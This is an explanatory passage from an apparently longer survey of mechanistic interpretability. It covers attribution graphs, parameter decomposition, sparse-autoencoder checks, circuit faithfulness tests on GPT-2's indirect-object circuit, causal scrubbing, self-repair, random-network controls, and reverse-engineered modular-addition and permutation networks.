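Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also showed a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead,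 the model answered "Sacramento".

That experiment is convincing because it changed the original model's answer in a way the graph predicted. Some of the researchers' other checks are weaker. During an intervention, the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects on features before that layer are bound to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

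The researchers roughly estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

When the graphs fail, it is often because they take attention patterns as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In other cases, the error terms hide the answer. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, the graph at the scrambled words was almost all error, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

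The substitute can also reach the right answer through different steps from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the same features in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer.

### Dividing the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders approximate a network's activations. Parameter decomposition, a newer approach, instead divides the weights, which do the computing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presented an early version, and Bushnaq and colleagues later extended the approach to a small language model.

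The weights between two sets of activations form a table, or matrix, W. Bushnaq and colleagues write it as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v and outputs that amount in the direction u. A piece outputs nothing when the activations are perpendicular to its v.

The method trains a set of pieces to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to be needed as rarely as possible. For any given input, removing any combination of the unneeded pieces should also leave the output unchanged. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unnecessary. But removing just one changes the output by 5, so under this rule both are necessary. The method searches for the combinations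 of removals that change the output most, and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

Bushnaq and colleagues divided a four-layer model with 67 million weights into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each word. Many were easy to describe, such as one that responds to "and", "or" and "but".

The method also works on attention layers, where attribution graphs are limited. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and researchers had usually treated each head as a part. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that directs attention to recent words in several heads at once. Removing one piece sharply reduced attention to those words. They also used what they had learned to manually edit the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

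The account is far from complete. With every piece kept, the divided model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 per cent of its training. When the researchers removed the pieces that each input supposedly didn't need, it only matched the original at between 8 and 12 per cent of its training. A long enough search also found combinations of removals that ruined the output entirely, although the researchers argue that perfect resistance to such a search wouldn't be desirable.

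Another difficulty is that many different sets of pieces can add up to the same weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. They applied this method to Qwen-3-8B, which is more than a hundred times larger than the model above. But any doubt about those activation features also applies to the pieces tied to them.

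### Are these parts real?

One reason to doubt activation features is that sparse autoencoders also find easily described features in networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues also looked for differences between trained and random networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), a revised version of the random-weights study described earlier. Features in later layers of trained networks tended to respond to a wider range of words, while those in random networks remained tied to one word or a few. The description scores of trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores did separate the two in networks with a single layer. So trained networks do contain features that random ones lack, but a high description score is poor evidence that a given feature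 is one of them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a related experiment, in which the network was trained but the autoencoder was partly random. In one version, each feature had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. These autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions predicted when features were active, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The limit of 37 degrees still leaves a feature considerable freedom to move towards a useful direction, so the result is less damning than it sounds. When the directions were fixed, editing scores fell to about 0.6, and the autoencoder reproduced only 58 per cent of the variation in activations instead of 85. The paper presents its results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

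The features also depend on how many the researchers ask for. In a larger autoencoder, a feature for punctuation might split into separate features for commas and full stops. Features can also merge. In the example with two units, French text with a date produced activations of 0.5 and 0.87, which form an arrow of length 1. Describing this arrow correctly takes two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single extra feature for "French date" would reduce the penalty to λ. If French dates are common, training will favour this extra feature even though the network represents French and dates separately.

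Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders on this point. The number of features the transcoders used rose almost in proportion to their capacity, while the number of weight pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as capacity grew eightfold. Splitting one piece into many overlapping ones would break the rule about removals, because leaving the supposedly unneeded copies in place would distort the output. The stable count removes one reason to doubt the pieces, but it doesn't prove they are the right ones.

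The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems with autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change from one training run to the next.

If features are the network's real parts, they should probably be useful in practice. In 2025 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A weighted sum of activations, fitted to labelled examples, did better than the features on unfamiliar kinds of message. Defenders of autoencoders reply that this simpler method works only when someone already knows what to look for and has examples of it, whereas an autoencoder can find things nobody expected.

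The reply is reasonable, and some evidence supports it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose each rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. Instead, they found features for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", that were active before the line began. Changing those features changed how the line ended. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, but a detector for a known property would probably not have led them to look for these features at all.

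### Is there one correct division?

Complaints about splitting assume that a network has one true set of parts, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues question in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of an animal, because mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. On this view, researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what the network does. The best division may then depend on whether they want to control the network's outputs or detect deception.

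Rabiza makes a similar point about Bricken and colleagues, who treated the number of features as a way to adjust how finely they viewed the network. A developer looking for a fault may need a fine view, while a user may be better served by a coarse one. Rabiza also answers the objection that a network isn't a mechanism because its description leaves out the hardware. The same computation can run on different machines, so a description of what the parts do can be informative without specifying what they are made of.

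This answer works well for punctuation that splits into commas and full stops, since both descriptions can be correct at once, but it defends the "French date" feature poorly. Biologists can say how cells make up an organ, but the network in the example has no separate part for French dates. Deleting that feature to affect only French dates would also disturb how the network handles other French text and other dates.

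Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for something inside the network and sometimes for the property it represents. In their terms, something inside a system represents a property only if its function is to carry information about that property and so guide behaviour. On this definition, a direction in a random network that responds to the word "the" doesn't represent the word, because no later part of the network has been trained to use that direction.

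### Networks trained to be easy to divide

Researchers can train networks that are easier to divide, instead of looking for better ways to divide ordinary ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study from OpenAI, describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero. This discourages superposition, because reading a feature spread over 100 units takes 100 nonzero weights, compared with a single weight for a feature that has its own unit.

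The OpenAI researchers compared sparse and ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain one weight at a time. This worked for a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones, where the same weight can play different roles in many circuits.

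It is less clear what these models reveal about ordinary networks. One hopeful idea is that an ordinary network approximates a much larger sparse one, in which features don't have to share units. If so, a sparse network might show the computation that an ordinary one performs in compressed form. But two networks can predict text equally well and still work differently, just as two animals can produce the same behaviour through different circuits.

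The OpenAI researchers propose to close this gap by linking a sparse model's representations to those of an ordinary model, so that the sparse model can stand in for the ordinary one. To apply an explanation of the sparse model to the ordinary one, they would then need to show that changing corresponding parts of the two models has the same effects, as Anthropic's researchers tried to do with their substitute.

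People could avoid the problem by using the easily divided networks, if these performed well enough. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, suggest building hardware with limited communication between its parts, which would force networks to keep related computations together. They argue mostly by analogy with simpler models, such as decision trees, which are easy to follow and do well on small tables of data. They also cite an experiment in which penalising long connections made networks more modular with little loss of performance, though only on small tasks.

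## When does a circuit found in a network count as sufficient?

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Neuroscientists call cells sufficient if stimulating them starts a behaviour while the rest of the animal goes on working. Researchers can set a harder test for a circuit in an artificial network, because they can disable nearly everything outside it.

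### Keep the circuit and disable the rest

The researchers run the network on a set of examples and overwrite the activations outside the circuit with uninformative values, which is called ablation. They then compare the task scores of the full network (M), the circuit (C), and the fully ablated network (B).

faithfulness = (C − B) / (M − B)

Faithfulness is 100 per cent for a circuit that does as well as the full network, and zero for one that does no better than the fully ablated network. Suppose the full network scores 4 on the task and the circuit scores 3. If the fully ablated network scores 0, faithfulness is 3/4, or 75 per cent. If it scores 2, because the ablation left some useful information in place, faithfulness is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 50 per cent, even though the circuit does the task equally well in both cases.

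The ratio can also exceed 100 per cent, for example when a circuit omits parts that work against the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 348 per cent for a circuit in one small model and 7 per cent for a circuit in another. Both results are failures, because a circuit is supposed to match the network's performance.

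### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known study of this kind is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it incomplete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A person could find the answer by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the other. The researchers argue that the model does much the same.

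A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. Over 100,000 sentences, the result averaged 3.56, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

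To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They took what one head sends to a chosen destination, replaced it with what the head would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They call this path patching. It led them to 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
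| Previous token heads | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | look back from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | send a similar signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | pass the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
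| Name mover heads | 3 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | mostly copy names if the name movers stop working |

The researchers also tested these roles. When they calculated what a name mover would output if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

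The S-inhibition heads carried two signals, one indicating which name is repeated and the other indicating where it first appeared. Reversing the name signal reduced the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99. Reversing both reduced it to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

Wang and colleagues then used their account to make the model fail. If the model relies on repetition, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model wrongly predicted "John" over "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

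### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria, the first of which was faithfulness. With every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full score. This percentage assumes a baseline of zero. The researchers left the model's multilayer perceptrons intact, and the model couldn't do the task at all when they disabled every perceptron layer after the first. The circuit's 26 heads are therefore sufficient only in a network whose perceptrons still work.

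A faithful circuit can also miss half of a mechanism. Suppose a network contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which can produce the answer. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful. To reveal the omission, a researcher can remove that sub-circuit from both the explanation and the network: the explanation now contains nothing, while the network still answers correctly. Completeness, the second criterion, generalises this test. For every set K of parts in the circuit, the following gap should be small:

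incompleteness = |score of circuit without K − score of network without K|

Twenty-six heads form about 67 million sets, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced only small gaps. But when they built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit and the model can therefore behave very differently when the same heads are removed from both.

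The third criterion, minimality, requires every part of the circuit to contribute. Some heads matter only when others are missing, so for each head the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its effect. With those other heads removed, every head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the full model's score, which is a low threshold.

They also tried a simpler circuit with only 13 of the heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit was the better explanation, but removing random sets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. Omitting both heads that raise the score and heads that lower it can leave the score almost unchanged, so a close match to the model's score is weak evidence that a circuit has the right parts.

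### Zeros, averages and other inputs

An experimenter also has to choose what replaces the activations outside the circuit. Suppose a head's activation is 10 when the repeated name came first in the sentence and 12 when it came second. Later parts of the network may depend on a value near 11, so replacing the activation with zero can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to names. Replacing it with the average, 11, preserves the usual level, but the head never produces exactly that value. Resampling copies the activation from another input, which gives a normal value of 10 or 12 that is unrelated to the current sentence.

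Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling a part's activations rather than replacing them with zeros or averages. When researchers say that a part doesn't matter, they usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work just as well without it. Resampling tests the first claim, while the other two methods turn the network into a slightly different one.

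The ablation, including the choice of inputs to average over, also partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names. These averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not that one of the names is repeated. Their circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it determines that a name should come next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, advise researchers who want to include that step to replace activations with zeros instead.

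Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a Tracr network that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. One of its connections carries only the letters' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the calculation, but replacing its value with one from another input, called resampling, changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on which intervention is used. Other researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this network, and the methods seemed to make mistakes because they were based on resampling while the answer key assumed zeros. Miller and colleagues changed the key to match and adapted two of the methods to score connections directly. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

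### Causal scrubbing

Overwriting everything outside a circuit tests which parts belong to it, but not what those parts do. Redwood Research proposes causal scrubbing, which extends resampling to test both. Researchers state a hypothesis about what each part computes, then work out which activations should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right.

For example, suppose a network takes in three numbers and computes whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second and part D combines the results, while the third number and part C don't matter. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). The first number is greater than 3 in both, so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. B's activations are not interchangeable, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come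 from any input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making random replacements wherever the hypothesis allows them. If the network maintains its average performance, the hypothesis passes. If A actually compared the first number with 6, swapping A's activation for 5 with its activation for 8 could change the output, and performance would probably fall.

This test is much stricter than ablating the rest of the network, but how strict it is depends on the hypothesis. A vague hypothesis, under which almost nothing is interchangeable, permits few replacements and passes easily. Redwood Research acknowledges that even a specific hypothesis can pass and be wrong, because the test checks which inputs a part treats alike, not the exact value it represents. Miller and colleagues point out that the test is often impractical because it treats every path from input to output separately,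 and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### How stable are the scores?

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any ablation test: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate parts or connections, what replacement values to use, which positions in the text to ablate, whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to do this to the circuit or to the rest of the network. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

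They then varied some of these choices for the indirect-object circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised its faithfulness considerably. Resampling tended to lower it, as did ablating at every word. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular words, but had tested it by ablating heads. The test closest to their description gave a median faithfulness score well over 100 per cent.

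The circuit's score also depended on whether the experimenter averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent if the experimenter averages first, as Wang and colleagues did. If she first calculates a percentage for each sentence, she gets 75 and 200, which average 137.5 per cent.

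Averaging first can therefore hide errors on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores for single sentences varied widely even when they kept the method fixed. A few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name. This variation seems more serious than the disagreement between methods, because a circuit that reproduces the model's preference only on average doesn't explain what the model does with a particular sentence. Researchers can settle some of the disagreement between methods by matching the test to the claim, for example by ablating connections when the circuit consists of connections.

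### Networks that repair themselves

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they had found all the name movers, they ablated the three they knew about, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and one of the negative heads, which had been lowering the correct name's score, now raised it.

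Researchers call this self-repair. Compensation took hours in zebra finches, but a network compensates while processing a single sentence. Its weights don't need to change, because the ablation changes the inputs to later parts, which then respond differently.

Wang and colleagues guessed that parts of a network compensate for ablated ones because of dropout, a training technique that switches off activations at random so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that other layers compensated for an ablated attention layer even in language models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a million words and word fragments of ordinary text. For many heads in the later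 layers, other parts of the model restored some but not all of the lost contribution.

Self-repair makes it harder to tell whether a part is necessary. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit difference of 3.5. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would leave 1.5. If it leaves 3 instead, other parts have made up three-quarters of the loss, and an experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the head contributes 0.5.

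Path patching measures how much a head normally contributes directly to the output by holding the other heads at their original activations. Removing the head and letting the others respond shows whether the network can still do the task without it. The name movers contribute a great deal but are barely necessary, so a claim that a part "matters" should specify whether the experiment measured direct contribution or necessity.

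Self-repair also makes it harder to decide which parts belong in a circuit. We could explain how GPT-2 small normally chooses "Mary" without most of what the backup heads do, but we need those heads to predict what happens after damage. Wang and colleagues included them because completeness requires a circuit to behave like the network under damage as well.

### Comparison with random circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compares published circuits with random ones, because a score of 87 per cent would mean little if most circuits of the same size reached it. The researchers built each random circuit by following random paths through the network from input to output until they had enough connections to match the published circuit's size.

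The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. So was a circuit in the same model that completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. This is good evidence that the researchers had found connections that matter for each task, but not that they had found all of them, because even a large random circuit is likely to omit a few important connections.

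Shi and colleagues also set three much stricter tests:

- On a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- With the circuit ablated, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- No connection in the circuit should be dispensable.

Two Tracr circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text, found in a small transformer, passed the second and third. A circuit for completing programmers' notes passed only the third. The indirect-object circuit and the circuit for years failed all three. The researchers could remove about 20 per cent of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness.

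A circuit that fails such strict tests can still be useful, since an explanation can omit small effects and still be informative. Researchers also commonly ablate a circuit to show how much damage this does. Shi and colleagues found that ablating these two circuits did more damage than ablating the entire model when they replaced activations with ones from similar sentences, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

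### The dead salmon

Researchers can also check whether their method finds explanations where there is nothing to explain. Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) describes a famous example in which scientists put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis of the time found places in the scan where the signal seemed to track the task.

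A typical brain scan consists of about 130,000 voxels, or small volumes. Bennett, Baird and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, point out that with that many voxels, at least one false positive is almost certain. If noise passes a test one time in a thousand, about 130 voxels will pass by chance. Scientists can prevent this by making the test stricter as the number of voxels grows. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the study with changing how researchers think about such corrections.

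*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar control. Researchers should apply their method to the trained network and to copies with random weights, which have learned nothing, and then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

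The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers. Random layers pass on much of the information in the words, so a successful probe may reveal little about what training has added.

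In another model, Pythia-160m, the probes did find something that training had added. They predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations. The numbers that represent the words at the start of the network accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38 per cent. The probes did significantly better than that in the trained model's final layers.

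To test a circuit, researchers would run the same search on a random network and check whether it also finds a small subset of components that reproduces that network's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which this has occurred. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, as the paper notes, because a wrong explanation of a trained network could still beat every explanation of a random one.

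### The circuit as a benchmark

Researchers still use the indirect-object task to test new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because GPT-2 small gets some of the sentences wrong. The model's accuracy in that study was 79.7 per cent, well below the 99.3 per cent in Wang and colleagues' study, which counted only whether the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. A circuit that explains the average preference between two names may not explain these failures.

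The circuit is also so well known that language models can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads and explains step by step how they produce the name. An AI agent that reports the published circuit may therefore have remembered it instead of discovering it. The published circuit is also neither complete nor minimal, so an agent could be marked wrong for correctly including a head that the published version omits.

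Barez and colleagues propose a common framework that would evaluate such claims along five dimensions instead of by a single score.

### Knowing which parts matter

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, object that many studies locate the parts that affect a behaviour but do not specify what each part does or how the parts work together. They note, for example, that neuroscientists had long known which brain areas were involved in speech, but understood the areas' functions better only after proposing the computational steps that speech requires. Vilas and colleagues therefore want researchers to work at several of Marr's levels at once, so that a theory of the task guides the search for parts.

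The objection is correct about faithfulness scores. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels "name mover" and "duplicate token head", their circuit would still have scored 87 per cent, because the score depends only on which heads they kept.

The best reply is that researchers can test the roles with other experiments, as Wang and colleagues did. They began with a three-step procedure for the task, matched groups of heads to the steps, and showed that reversing the signals between the groups reverses the model's answer. Vilas and colleagues themselves cite the study as a good example of dividing a circuit into parts with activities. Researchers can also test such roles with causal scrubbing.

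Wang and colleagues didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or what the perceptrons contribute. Without these steps, their explanation is incomplete by Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition, however high the circuit scores.

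## Is any trained network completely understood?

It is hard to explain completely how a network handles language, because even choosing between two names involves many parts of GPT-2 small. Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation with much smaller networks that learn one kind of arithmetic.

The task is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Modulo 113, the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, each with one right answer.

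### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but failed on the rest. It learned to answer the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the examples, a delay called grokking. The network seemed to have memorised its examples first and found a general method later, so the researchers looked for that method in its weights.

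They found that the network arranges the 113 numbers around a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where

w = 360° × k / 113

and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit. With k = 14, the number 50 sits at about 70 degrees and 80 at about 328. These add up to 398 degrees, which is a full turn plus 38, and 17 sits at 38 degrees.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them by identities from school trigonometry, such as

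cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a single circle, some wrong answers come very close. With k = 14, both 9 and 25 score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5, while 9 and 25 score only about 1.4. The right answer is the only one at which all five waves peak together.

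As evidence for this account, Nanda and colleagues showed that the formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (one for each combination of input pair and possible answer). They also found that 433 of the 512 units in the multilayer perceptron closely followed simple combinations of waves from a single circle, and that replacing the units' activations with those combinations had no effect on accuracy.

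The researchers also removed frequencies, meaning values of k, from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five key frequencies greatly increased the network's error, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the error by 70 per cent, so most of what the explanation left out was interference.

The account also helped to explain grokking. By tracking the five frequencies during training, Nanda and colleagues found that the method formed gradually, well before the network could answer new pairs. The network's accuracy did not reveal this change. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost its memorised answers, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

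### A second method

The researchers described the network as fully reverse-engineered. Within months, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that similar networks could add by a different method, which it named the Pizza. It named the first method the Clock.

The Pizza method uses the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre, and the one between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, so the network can compute the sum from the line the midpoint is on.

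This fails when two numbers sit opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The Pizza score therefore has an extra factor, which shrinks to zero as the numbers approach opposite positions:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Working modulo 59, Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to weight both numbers equally. When they kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Accuracy rose from 33 per cent with one circle to 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

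Zhong and colleagues also found networks that fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers, and at most 12 per cent of their deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. So even a complete account of one network would not cover every network trained to add.

### Opening the last black box

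Both studies had left a gap in the middle. They described what goes into the multilayer perceptron and what comes out, but not how its units turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for Pizza networks. (Lawrence Chan, one of the authors, had also worked on the original study.)

The midpoint's direction gives half the sum of the two angles, so the perceptron has to double it. Yip and colleagues showed that it does this by estimating the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle. The total would be exactly proportional to the required score if there were infinitely many units, but with the network's actual number the error was between 3 and 5 per cent.

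They also explained why the complete scores of their main example, a Pizza network, fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. Its units also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, and this wave helps most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the Pizza method is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind but thought they played little part in the final answers.

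### Are the two methods really one?

Researchers tried to unify these accounts in two 2025 papers with largely the same authors. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compared the networks' algorithm to an old result about remainders. If a positive whole number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Either remainder alone would leave several candidates.

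A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller divisors in this way, so the networks use approximate information about the answer. Each unit in the first layer responds when the answer lies in a certain neighbourhood on one circle, and the circles together narrow the answer to one number. The theory predicts that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments with many prime and composite moduli matched this prediction. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of implementing the same general method.

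Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the Clock does not occur in practice. They examined the inputs to the units in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a Clock network, these inputs should place each pair of numbers on the rim of a circle, at the angle of its sum. Instead, the pairs filled a disc, as midpoints do, and the two networks looked almost the same.

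This is strong evidence against the claim that Clock networks have already added the angles by the time the signal reaches these units. It is weaker evidence that the networks work identically from there on, because Zhong and colleagues had found that the Pizza network's output scores depended heavily on the difference between the two numbers, while the Clock network's depended on it much less. The general method described by McCracken and colleagues covers both networks partly because it does not specify how each one combines the numbers.

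### Three accounts of shuffling

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine permutations. Rearranging five cards by one rule and then by another is equivalent to a single rearrangement. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and the network has to name the combined result for any of the 14,400 ordered pairs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of modular addition to this task. It proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix that acts like a rotation, and multiplies the two matrices.

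Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in one trivial case. In their account, the units sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the first card to the fifth place. The result can be identified from enough of the cosets it belongs to.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by removing the units that did not fit it, which left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. They also predicted that the networks would work better if the units made negative sums positive instead of setting them to zero. The error did fall, which they saw no reason to expect if the networks multiplied matrices.

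Then Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure missing from both accounts. The networks learn a small set of points that the matrices move onto one another. For four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each rearrangement of the cards swaps the corners. The matrices in the first account move these points, and each coset in the second is a set of rearrangements that send a given point to the same place.

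Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' targeted changes on a network that the coset account could not fit. The results went in the same direction, so those tests were weaker evidence than they seemed.

### Explanations as proofs

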